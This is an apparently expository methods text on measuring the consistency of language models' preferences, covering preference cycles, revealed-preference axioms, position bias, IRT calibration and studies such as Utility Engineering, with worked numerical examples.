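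Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely whatever the utilities are, which allows an easy check. If a model's choices keep cycling in the same direction on repeated runs, Bradley–Terry noise is a poor explanation, and the model may have cyclic preferences or a habit of choosing by position.

A baseline that accounts for the spacing between items is better than the coin-flip rate. For each model, Jee and Shaw fitted a Bradley–Terry strength to each film, simulated answers from those strengths, and counted the cycles. The simulated rates were 16.1% to 19.9% and the actual rates were 3.8% to 12.7%, so the models' choices were more orderly than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. This is probably because the models ran at temperature zero and gave almost the same answer every time, whereas the simulation draws each answer afresh. Chawla and colleagues found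 the opposite in one model's answers to moral dilemmas, which had more large violations than a single noisy ordering would produce.

Cycle rates from different studies also have different denominators. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), three models judged which of two long answers was better, with cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude any triad (a set of three options) in which one option wins both of the first two comparisons, because no cycle is then possible. Excluding those triads raises the coin-flipper's rate from 25% to 33%, so Gemini-2.5's 15.3% can't be compared directly with Jee and Shaw's 12.7%.

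### Triads that share a comparison

With ten options there are 45 comparisons and 120 triads, and each comparison belongs to eight triads. Scoring all 120 triads as separate items is a problem because triads that share a comparison aren't independent. Suppose a model ranks the ten options consistently apart from one slip. If it picks the lowest-ranked option over the highest-ranked one, that pair forms a cycle with each of the eight options in between, so one answer makes eight triads fail. If the slip is between two neighbors in the ranking, they change places and no triad fails.

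This breaks the assumption of local independence. The fit would count the eight fails as eight pieces of evidence about the model, when they are one, and so overstate the precision of the model's ability estimate. It may also overstate the discrimination of those triads, because they tend to pass and fail together for reasons unrelated to ability.

One remedy is to use only triads that have no comparison in common, but this discards most of them. Seven options contain 35 triads, of which at most 7 can avoid sharing a comparison, and nine options contain 84, of which at most 12 can. Asking each comparison again for every triad helps only if the model's answers vary between runs. Another remedy is to treat the whole set as one item and give it a graded score, such as the smallest number of answers that would have to change to remove every cycle. That number is one for the slip between the highest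 and lowest options.

Triads have a further weakness, their high chance level. A random chooser passes 75% of the time, so the pass rate can rise only from 75% to 100% as ability increases. The Rasch formula starts from zero, so the fit needs the floor parameter described earlier. If the pass rate follows the usual S-curve above that floor, the standard formula for the information in one answer gives about six triads, at the best possible difficulty, to match one item without a floor. For swapped pairs, which have a floor of 50%, it gives about three.

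### Budget choices, GARP and the Afriat index

Economists usually test consistency with purchases. Suppose a model has $12 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys 5 apples and 2 pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys 2 apples and 5 pears. Each time, it spends the full $12 and passes up the other bundle, which would have cost $9. If it always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed set of preferences can explain both choices.

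The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including ones that run through a chain of choices. *Revealed Rationality* gives the definition. Let x_t be the bundle chosen at prices p_t, and write p·x for the cost of a bundle x at prices p. Bundle x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if the model could have afforded x_s when it chose x_t:

p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t

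It is revealed preferred if a chain of such steps leads from x_t to x_s. GARP then requires that x_t was not strictly cheaper than x_s when the model chose x_s:

if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, then p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s

Economists care about this condition because of Afriat's theorem. A finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every choice maximizes within its budget. If a model passes, therefore, no further test of the same choices could rule out that it is maximizing a utility function.

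The chance of passing at random depends on the budgets. In the fruit example, a model that picks a random point on each budget line passes 89% of the time. With five purchases at each set of prices instead of one, it passes about 25% of the time. Researchers therefore simulate random choosers on the actual budgets, a check called the Bronars test. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), and the simulated choosers scored lower than both the model and people. But a model that always spends everything on the first good listed would also pass GARP, because its choices are consistent with wanting only that good. Chen and colleagues recognize that a high score could come from choices that mostly spend the whole budget on one good.

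GARP is pass/fail, so a tiny contradiction counts as much as a large one. The Afriat efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how severe the contradictions are. It shrinks every budget to a fraction e of its size when determining what the model could have afforded, and its value is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the fruit example, the rejected bundle cost $9 out of a $12 budget. Once the budget falls below $9, the bundle is no longer affordable, so the index is 9/12, or 0.75.

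The index depends only on the worst contradiction, so a model may get the same 0.75 whether it makes this mistake once in fifty purchases or ten times. It can also equal 1 even though GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget. *Revealed Rationality* proves that drawing prices at random from continuous distributions removes the second problem with probability 1, provided the model always spends its full income. Money-pump indices instead measure how much money a trader could extract from the contradictions. They are positive exactly when GARP fails, but a small change in a purchase can make them jump. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains another alternative, the Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of the choices that together satisfy GARP. It reflects how many choices are at fault, but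 it is hard to compute for large data sets.

For calibration, a graded index keeps more information than a pass or fail only if the budgets are demanding enough to produce contradictions.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Some of the scores that Liu and colleagues report are hard to explain by preferences. Zephyr-7B-beta, a small model from 2023, compared summaries of the same text. It avoided cycles in 87.8% of the five-summary tests, while random choices would avoid them in 12%. But when two summaries swapped places, it kept its choice only 52.8% of the time, barely more than chance. Its answers clearly followed some pattern, and position is the obvious candidate. If a test always lists the summaries in the same order, a model that always picks the first one in each pair will produce a ranking without cycles.

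*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) calculates how consistent a model can appear when it usually gives the same answer regardless of the target. In the study's word game, a model knows which two objects out of two lists are the target and has to pick one description from a fixed menu, such as "about the size of a football", to help another player find them. Each item appears twice, with the menu in a different order. A hypothetical model that picks the same description for 93% of items, whatever the target is, would agree with itself about 87% of the time, because 0.93 × 0.93 is 0.865 and the remaining picks sometimes match too. Anyone who saw only that consistency score would think the model was doing the task.

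Huynh corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the model's own option frequencies would produce, and calls the rest "excess". For the imagined model, the excess is zero. Seven open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters all had positive excess on the menu of sizes, from 0.024 to 0.260 across three ways of scoring their answers. On the other three menus, the models showed no reliable sensitivity to the target. When the options were lettered and the model answered with a letter, agreement was at or below chance in all 32 combinations of model, menu and label style, and in 11 of these the model chose the same letter every time.

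The same subtraction could be used on repeated preference questions, but the correction should be based only on how often the model picks each position or letter. It should not remove a strong liking for a particular option, because that is what a preference test measures.

Even after this correction, a model may be consistent because it responds to the wrong feature of the question. In 8 of Huynh's 21 combinations of model and scoring method, the chosen descriptions were not detectably better than random ones at singling out the target, with 125 items. All eight still had positive excess, so the models were responding to the items, but apparently not to the property the game was supposed to measure.

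Questionnaires have the same problem on a larger scale. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 personality and risk instruments. Some instruments include reverse-keyed items, on which agreeing indicates less of the trait. For example, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, in opposite directions. If F is a model's average answer on the forward items, R its average on the reverse-keyed ones, and m the midpoint of the scale, then

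trait = m + (F − R)/2
response bias = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every item gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a response bias of 1. Without the reverse-keyed items, it would appear to score high on neuroticism, and that score would seem very reliable.

Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among the items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but the items on balanced instruments barely correlated. On the personality inventory, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Meyer and colleagues found less bias in proprietary models than in open ones, but still more than in the average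 person. The results also hold for choices between gambles, where the equivalent of reverse keying is to label the risky option A in some problems and B in others.

IRT doesn't protect against this, because its discrimination estimates, like alpha, depend on items being passed and failed together. If a model can pass most items in a consistency test through a position habit, models with a strong habit will do so, and the fit will give those models high ability and those items high discrimination. The test design has to keep the habit from raising the total, by giving each item type equal numbers of layouts where the habit leads to a pass and where it leads to a fail.

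Averaging can also make inconsistent models look consistent. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the presentation order changed the ranking of moral principles, or the contradictions, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when they averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed the lenient rule, with nearly identical rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the model's averaged ranking matched none of its rankings from the individual sets.

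Averaging a model's preferences over the two orders can hide a cycle. Suppose that in one order the model prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.9, and A to C with probability only 0.4, which is a cycle. In the other order the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The averages are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.65, which give the ranking A, B, C. Mazeika and colleagues pool the two orders, which is reasonable for estimating utilities. But a consistency item should detect the cycle, so it has to be scored before the orders are averaged.

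### Scores near the ceiling

Recent models pass many of these tests almost every time. Repeating a question at temperature zero now shows very little, since three of Jee and Shaw's eight models gave the same answer on every repeat. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, every model satisfied monotonicity (roughly, preferring more of a good thing to less), but they were all sensitive to position and to the other options on the menu.

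Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and government policies. They fitted utilities to most of the choices and used them to predict the rest. Accuracy averaged 0.944 and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000 across the 28 combinations of model and area. Each model's average fell between 0.934 and 0.956. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, scored 0.936, and DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger one, 0.934.

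The choice of options helps explain this. In the religion questions, the number of lives ranged from 1 to 1,000, so many pairs were lopsided. Accuracy averaged 0.986 on those questions and 0.921 on policies, where no such number separates the options. Jee and Shaw's fitted strengths predicted only 69% to 83% of held-out film choices, probably in part because their procedure picked films of similar strength by design. A ceiling may therefore reflect the gaps between the options more than the models' consistency.

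IRT can't correct for items that are too easy once the results are in. As with benchmark questions, an item that every model passes has no finite difficulty estimate, and an item that nearly every model passes is almost as bad. If 30 models each have a 97% chance of passing an item, there is a 40% chance that all of them pass. Even if one fails, the standard error of the item's difficulty is about 1.1, compared with 0.37 for an item that half the models pass. With an estimate of b = −3.5, the true difficulty could easily be anywhere from −5.5 to −1.5.

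Designers can keep scores below the ceiling by using closer options, more options per set or more varied budgets. Repeated runs add no information about a model that always gives the same answer, so useful variation for such a model can only come from changing the question.

### Whether consistent preferences act as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman mainly asked whether these very consistent preferences affect anything else a model does. They had the same seven models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. The outcome came from the top third of the model's utilities in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other models, which didn't see the promise, judged which text was better.

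Texts written for a high-utility outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, and larger utility gaps didn't raise the win rate. The models could do better, since texts written after an explicit appeal to make the greatest possible effort won 76.8% of the time against texts from the same prompt without it. Texts from prompts that called the model "world-class" won 61.2% of the time against texts from prompts that called it "skilled". When success was tied to a harmful outcome, texts won 40.5% of the time against those from a prompt with no outcome. On the essay task, letting the models reason first didn't make high-utility outcomes more effective.

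Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the choice tests don't detect desires of the kind that motivate animals. That is plausible, but their experiment tests only one way preferences could affect behavior. An appeal for effort is an instruction, which these models are trained to follow, while a sponsor's promise is background information about what happens afterwards. A model might ignore the promise while writing and still act on its preferences when it has an outcome to choose. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An ability estimate from a preference-consistency test would therefore describe how a model answers forced choices, and separate experiments would have to show which other behavior correlates with it.

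## What makes a preference question hard

Multiplying two six-digit numbers is harder than multiplying two one-digit numbers for every model, so giving each item a single difficulty value loses little information. A preference question can be hard for two reasons. Its descriptions may be long, technical or ambiguous, which will probably trouble most models, especially weak ones. Or the model may value the two options almost equally, which depends on the model's own values.

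Mazeika and colleagues give an example of a near-tie. When they offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, either $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever came first. It picked $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. All three questions are equally easy to read. The first was hard only because GPT-4o values a car at somewhere near $3,000.

Suppose that two models are equally reliable, but one values a car at $3,000 and the other at $10,000. Each item asks a question in both orders, and a model passes if it picks the same option twice. If both models answer near-ties at random and pick a clearly better option 95% of the time, these are the pass rates:

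| Item | Model that values a car at $3,000 | Model that values a car at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 or a car | 50% | 91% |
| $10,000 or a car | 91% | 50% |

IRT would give both items the same difficulty because each has an average pass rate of about 70%, but that difficulty is wrong for both models on both items.

Even completely random answers are ambiguous. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) rank random choosers by how rational they are. Someone who picks every option equally often ranks at the top, because a person who is indifferent between all the options could choose that way. They note that an earlier measure, which doesn't allow for indifference, puts the same behavior at the bottom. A language model that answers every question at random might be indifferent to everything or might not understand anything, and we can't tell which from its choices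 alone.

### Why choices can't separate precision from value

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of picking the first of two options equal λ(u₁ − u₂), the choice precision multiplied by the utility gap. If we multiply λ by 4 and divide every utility by 4, the log-odds stay the same. Two very different models can therefore make identical choices:

| | Strong preferences, low precision | Weak preferences, high precision |
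|---|---|---|
| Precision (λ) | 1 | 4 |
| Utilities of A, B and C | 2, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
| Picks A over B | 73% | 73% |
| Picks B over C | 73% | 73% |
| Picks A over C | 88% | 88% |

Asking each question a million times would give the log-odds almost exactly, but it wouldn't separate precision from the utility gap, because the log-odds depend only on their product. Adding more options doesn't help either, because each one adds an unknown utility.

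Ordinary IRT also requires choosing a zero and a unit for the scale, but one choice of each works for all the models because they share the same item difficulties. In a preference test, each model has its own utilities and therefore its own arbitrary unit, so a study of thirty models requires choosing thirty units. If all the models had the same utilities, this problem would mostly disappear, and a model with log-odds of 4 on a question would be four times as precise as one with log-odds of 1.

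Fixing the zero is easier. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which tests whether a model's utilities change with context, gives the outcome "no change" a utility of 0 in every context. We can then tell whether an outcome is better or worse than no change, but all the other utilities can still be multiplied by the same positive number.

Some comparisons don't need a unit. In both columns of the table, the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. Rescaling also doesn't change which outcomes have equal utility, which is all Mazeika and colleagues need to estimate how a model trades one thing for another. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

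Precision depends on the sampling temperature as well as the model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that when a model answers with a single token, its choice probabilities depend on its internal scores divided by the temperature. Doubling the temperature halves λ without changing the model. If a provider doesn't disclose the temperature, nobody can tell from the choices how much of the randomness comes from the model and how much from the sampler.

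### What *Utility Engineering* measured

Mazeika and colleagues' study is the main evidence that preferences become more coherent as models grow. It uses a Thurstonian model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry in which an option's utility varies from one answer to the next. Each option x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread s(x), and its utility on any occasion follows a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. The model picks the option with the higher utility at that moment, so

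P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and the squared spreads add up to 1, the model picks x 84% of the time. If the squared spreads add up to 4, it does so 69% of the time. Doubling every μ and every s changes nothing, so this formula has a free unit too.

The separate spreads allow some outcomes to be harder to judge than others. But Mazeika and colleagues assume that the two utilities vary independently, which is doubtful when the options have something in common. A model may value money more on one run than on another, yet still prefer $10,000 to $5,000 every time. If the two utilities varied independently, the uncertainty about money would make even this choice less reliable.

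For each model, the researchers fitted 1,000 numbers, a mean and a spread for each of 500 outcomes. They used 8,965 pairs and asked about each pair twenty times, ten times in each order. They then compared three measures of coherence with the models' scores on MMLU, the knowledge benchmark:

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
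| Accuracy of fitted utilities on new pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
| Rate of cycles | 33% | 2.5% | −0.79 (with the logarithm of the rate) |

Confidence is the share of the twenty answers that favor the more popular option. Random answers score 58.7% on average rather than 50%, because twenty coin flips rarely split evenly. The correlations are high but not very precise. With 23 models, a measured correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true one from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the range would be wider if we accounted for many of the models being related.

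The study also tested whether the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, equals the average utility of its two outcomes, as decision theory predicts. The gap between the two shrank as models' MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87, or −0.68 when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

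Finally, the researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while the model reads a description of the outcome. The probes did little better than chance in the smallest model and nearly as well as the fitted utilities in the largest.

These results show that larger models' choices are easier to summarize with a single set of utilities, but not whether this is because larger models have more orderly values or just because they are better at reading questions and answering in the required format.

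### Other explanations for the trend

Better comprehension could produce much of the trend. If a small model had values as orderly as a large one's but often misread the descriptions, its answers would be noisier, its confidence lower and its cycles more frequent. MMLU also uses lettered options, so a model that handles them badly would do worse on both tests.

The probes partly answer this objection, since they could have revealed orderly values inside the small models but didn't. But the researchers trained and tested them on the models' own choices. If those choices are noisy, a probe will look inaccurate even when the values inside are orderly. Larger models may also represent most things in a form that probes can read more easily. Running the same probes on a factual property, such as city size, would test this by showing whether their accuracy rises just as quickly with model size.

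Critics also objected that the order of the options often affected the answer more than their content did. Mazeika and colleagues replied that always picking "A" is how some models express indifference when they have to choose. They report that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much more accurate across many models, and they take this as strong evidence for their view.

Averaging would also help if position were simply a bias that adds to the log-odds, so the improvement doesn't settle the question. Suppose a model's preference for x over y adds 1 to the log-odds of picking x, and its position bias adds 2 to the log-odds of picking whichever option comes first. The model picks x 95% of the time when x comes first and 27% of the time when x comes second. The average, 61%, correctly favors x, but without the bias the model would pick x 73% of the time. Averaging the choice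 rates therefore corrects the direction of the preference but understates its strength.

This matters for the trend because Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer as models grow. A weaker position bias would raise average confidence even if precision and utilities stayed the same. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* avoids the problem by averaging log-odds instead of choice rates. In the example, the log-odds in favor of x are 3 in one order and −1 in the other, which average to the correct value, 1. For models that only return answers, this method requires enough repeated runs to estimate the log-odds in each order.

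The same study gives the best evidence on when position decides a choice. Seven open models chose between investment portfolios in both orders. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, position decided none of 1,260 comparisons. It decided 14% when the higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the researchers' formula gave the two portfolios equal utility. Position therefore matters mostly near indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues say. An additive bias would produce this pattern, because a small bias can only change a close choice. But the bias isn't constant for each model. Qwen 3 8B favored the first option on one set of portfolio pairs and the second option on another.

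The trend could also come from wider utility gaps. If large models care more about the differences between these 500 outcomes, all three coherence measures improve with no change in precision. A model with wider gaps relative to its noise does make more consistent choices, but we can't tell from the choice data whether it is better at acting on whatever values it has or just has stronger preferences.

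Mazeika and colleagues checked robustness by translating the questions into seven languages, changing the wording, punctuation and labels, and inserting the questions into long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. But they report these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were both fairly capable. Researchers would need to run the same checks on small models to explain why those models score lower.

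Among the newer models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, size made little difference, although many of the questions were easy.

*Utility Engineering* finds that the utilities of different models become more alike as MMLU scores rise. This is encouraging for calibration, because if strong models value the options similarly, they should find the same pairs close, and a single difficulty value for each pair would fit all of them fairly well. The reported correlation of −0.98 between MMLU and disagreement probably overstates the trend, since each point combines a model with its four nearest neighbors and adjacent points share most of their models. Some of the disagreement among small models may also be noise. Even so, a shared difficulty value is more plausible within a group of strong models than between strong and weak ones.

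### Difficulty beyond the utility gap

Economists have studied a similar problem in people. The simplest theory in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) is that the randomness of a choice depends only on the two options' positions on a utility scale. People who usually choose A over B and B over C should then choose A over C at least as reliably as they make either of the other choices. The alternative is that some pairs are harder to compare than others. For example, two health insurance plans that differ in price, doctors and coverage can be hard to compare even when one is clearly better for the person choosing.

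In a snack experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. They should therefore have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, but did so only 61% of the time. One explanation is that a chocolate bar is harder to compare with fruit snacks than with other chocolate.

Si shows that differences in taste explain the numbers just as well. Suppose that everyone has a fixed ranking:

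| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Nobody in this population finds any comparison difficult, yet their combined choices are exactly 84%, 58% and 61%. In this experiment and another on judging the similarity of images, Si found that differences between people explained the data well without assuming that some comparisons are harder than others.

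If you pool answers from many language models, a pair of options that looks hard on average may just be one on which the models disagree. The same could happen within a single model, since Chawla and colleagues found that several preference orderings often explained a model's choices better than one.

Some patterns do require comparison difficulty. Suppose 90% of people choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, and 60% choose A over C. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at least 80% would prefer both A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C, so 60% is too low. Si proves that the simple theory still can't explain this pattern when individual choices are noisy, as long as the noise depends only on utilities. One could look for the pattern in a single language model by asking each question many times in both orders. Neither near-ties nor switching between rankings could produce it.

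Experimenters can measure how hard a comparison is more directly when they know the right answer. Si describes a study in which Enke and Shubatt asked people which of two lotteries had the higher expected value, rather than which one they would choose. Among pairs of lotteries with the same difference in expected value, a higher error rate indicates a harder comparison.

Language models' choices also depend on more than the two options' utilities. In the portfolio study, the researchers added a third option that was worse than both of the others. If choices followed fixed utilities, the odds between the original two wouldn't change. On the study's index, where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.92, a score that corresponds to a shift in the odds of about 17%. Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.12, which corresponds to a shift by a factor of about 15. A pair's difficulty value may therefore hold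 only for the set of options in which the pair appears.

### Anchor items and factual comparisons

Anchor items, which are supposed to be equally difficult for every model, are a natural way to connect the models' scales. The obvious candidates are choices in which one option is better in every respect, since models can agree on these without sharing detailed values.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) is a possible source of items. It uses the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* to build 146 ladders, each a series of versions of an outcome in which a higher step should be better. Human reviewers found 35 ladders that needed revision, for example because a step changed more than one thing that mattered. GPT-5.5 then judged all 21 pairs of steps in each ladder, in both orders, giving the strongest case for and against the higher step being a genuine improvement before deciding. This is a careful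 way to remove bad items, but an ambiguity that a strong model resolves easily might still confuse a weak one.

The larger difficulty is that a ladder fixes the order of the options but not how much better one is than another. Two models may agree that saving twenty animals is better than saving ten, while one cares far more about the difference. The item is then easier for the model that cares more, so it isn't a true anchor. Larger differences between the options reduce this problem but push scores to the ceiling, as happened with the portfolios that had both a higher return and a lower risk. Even calling those portfolios better in every respect assumes something about values, because an investor who likes risk may reasonably prefer the riskier one.

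Lopsided items are more useful for measuring slips. Suppose that a model guesses on a share ε of questions because it has misread them, and follows the Bradley–Terry rule on the rest:

P = (1 − ε) σ(λ(u₁ − u₂)) + ε/2

When the utility gap is enormous, a model that has read the question always picks the better option, so P is 1 − ε/2. If a model gets 90% of such items right, ε is 0.2, meaning it guesses 20% of the time. Suppose the same model picks one option 80% of the time on an ordinary preference question. Guessing accounts for 10 of those 80 percentage points, and the other 70 come from the 80% of the time it didn't guess. So when it didn't guess, it picked that option 70/80, or 87.5%, of the time.

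Researchers can use factual comparisons to estimate ε without assuming anything about values. They might ask models which of two cities has more inhabitants, using the same labels and instructions as the preference questions and descriptions of similar length. The results would show how much of a weak model's inconsistency comes from the format. Even the weak models would need to know the facts, because otherwise a lack of knowledge would look like misreading.

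The correction removes guesses but leaves the product of λ and the utility gap. Setting a common unit would require assuming that a model is as precise about its preferences as it is about facts. This is a strong assumption because post-training may push a model to answer factual questions decisively and stay noncommittal about values.

A model's beliefs need to be checked separately from its preferences, because both can affect its choices. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that thinks cancer has already been cured may put little value on the news that it has been cured. The low utility would then reflect a mistaken belief, not indifference to cancer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues) asks a model for its probabilities as well as its choice, then estimates the costs that would best explain the choice. This separates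 beliefs from preferences if the model actually uses its stated probabilities when it chooses.

### A utility function imposed in advance

Another solution is for researchers to decide what the options are worth. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does this for portfolios with an expected return m and a standard deviation s, both in percent. It assumes that a portfolio's value is

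V = m − β(m² + s²)

where β measures dislike of risk. A scale parameter κ (kappa) converts differences in value into log-odds, so the log-odds of picking portfolio A over portfolio B are κ(V_A − V_B). At a sampling temperature of 1, κ is the same thing as the choice precision λ.

Suppose that portfolio A has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while B has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The study's estimates for two of its models imply the following choices, leaving position bias aside:

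| Model | β | κ | Difference in value (B − A) | Picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 5.1 | 99.95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 3.2 | 53% |

Both models value B more, but Llama's choice is close to 50/50. Most of the contrast comes from κ, which differs by a factor of 38.

The formula counts one percentage point of return as one unit of value for every model, so κ can be compared across models as a measure of precision only if that assumption holds. If investment returns carry little weight in Llama's preferences, its κ will be low however precise its choices about other things are. The study notes that κ can't be separated from strength of preference within a single two-option menu. Varying the portfolios identifies β, because β is a ratio and the unit cancels, but the meaning of κ still depends on the assumed unit.

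In one of the study's experiments, the researchers trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B toward the same β, with κ targets of 1, 2 and 4. The copies reached 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. One could say that training made the third copy about four times as precise as the first, or that it made its preferences about four times as strong. Both descriptions predict the same choices between two portfolios.

The κ estimates don't closely follow general ability. Within a family, κ rises with size, from 0.311 in Qwen 3 8B to 0.632 in Qwen 3 14B. But Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a far more capable model, has a κ of only 0.284. The formula fits Sonnet's choices worse than any other model's. When researchers impose the wrong utility function, choices that follow another rule look like noise, which lowers the κ estimate.

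The value also changes with the test. Here are three cases from the study:

| Model | Change | κ before | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Reworded prompt | 0.311 | 0.186 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Randomly selected portfolio pairs | 1.482 | 2.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning before the answer | 0.039 | 0.182 |

All seven open models had a higher κ on the random pairs than on the original pairs, which generally had larger differences in return and risk. Log-odds may therefore grow more slowly than the formula assumes when the gap is large, in which case κ would depend partly on which pairs the researchers chose. When a model writes out an argument for one portfolio before answering, the probability of its final answer mostly reflects that argument, even though the choice may still vary between runs.

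Money can serve as a unit for more kinds of options. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gives every item a utility in dollars and assumes that an offer's value is the item's utility minus its price. Precision would then be the change in log-odds per dollar. But this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to every model and at every price and, according to the paper's title, models' answers don't fit one set of dollar values.

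An imposed utility function is therefore best for comparing models within a narrow domain where the formula fits them all well. It doesn't give a general measure of how precisely a model acts on its preferences.

### Rating the text and separating two abilities

Designers could also estimate difficulty from the question itself. Under a written rubric, raters would score each item on features such as its length, the background knowledge it requires and the number of ways in which the options differ. They would do this without seeing any model's answers. A formula could then predict difficulty:

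b = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Here each q is a rating and each w is a weight estimated from the models' results. This method needs far fewer estimates than a separate difficulty for every item, which helps when there are only a few dozen models. It assumes that questions that look complicated to the raters are also hard for the models. Designers could check this assumption on factual comparisons, where mistakes are easy to identify.

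A rubric can measure how complex a question is, but not whether a particular model is nearly indifferent between the options. For example, no rating of "$3,000 or a car" would show that the choice is close for GPT-4o but not for another model.

A two-trait model would handle the sources of difficulty separately. It would give each model a comprehension ability and a choice precision. Comprehension would determine the share of guesses ε on each item, using the usual IRT formula:

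1 − ε = σ(θ_c − b_c)

where θ_c is the model's comprehension ability and b_c is how hard the question is to understand. Factual items would depend only on comprehension, while preference items would depend on both traits.

Two models can each choose A over B 80% of the time for different reasons. One understands every question and has a moderate preference for A. The other understands only 70% of questions, picks A 93% of the time on those, and chooses at random on the rest. As the designer makes A more attractive, the first model approaches 100% and the second levels off at 85%. Choice rates on items where A is much more attractive therefore separate two models that look identical on the original item.

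The method would work best if some models had high comprehension but low precision, or the reverse. If the strong models in a cohort have both and the weak ones have neither, it is hard to tell from the data which trait explains a failure. Deliberately confusing prompts could help, because they should reduce a model's comprehension without changing its values.

Neither method fixes the unit of utility. A designer could avoid that problem by scoring only the inconsistency that a model's own noise doesn't explain. The designer would fit a single set of utilities to the model's log-odds on each pair, estimated from the first half of its answers, and then check whether the second half contains more cycles than the fit predicts. The predicted number of cycles depends only on the product of precision and the utility gap, so the two don't have to be separated. This score would measure whether one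 set of utilities is enough to explain the model's choices, which is narrower than overall reliability. A model that is nearly indifferent to everything could still score well.

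## When one rising scale does not fit

Under the Rasch and two-parameter formulas, a higher position on the scale always makes a pass more likely. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but some tendencies cause failures both when they are too weak and when they are too strong. For example, an investor will lose money by taking every gamble and miss good ones by refusing them all. The formulas also fit poorly if a model switches between several rankings of the options, because no single set of utilities then describes its choices.

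### Too little and too much

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" for a systematic tendency such as risk aversion. Here a model's propensity θ is its position between two opposite tendencies, not an ability. Each item has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and a model will probably pass if its θ lies between them.

Their example is a choice between a red pot and a blue pot, where the right answer is the pot with more money and θ measures a liking for red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking does, so the upper limit on θ is higher. A liking for blue never leads to the wrong choice here, so neither item has a lower limit. Adding a green pot with the most money would create a lower limit, because a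 strong liking for either red or blue would then lead to the wrong choice.

The formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A σ(a(θ − b_l)) σ(a(b_u − θ))

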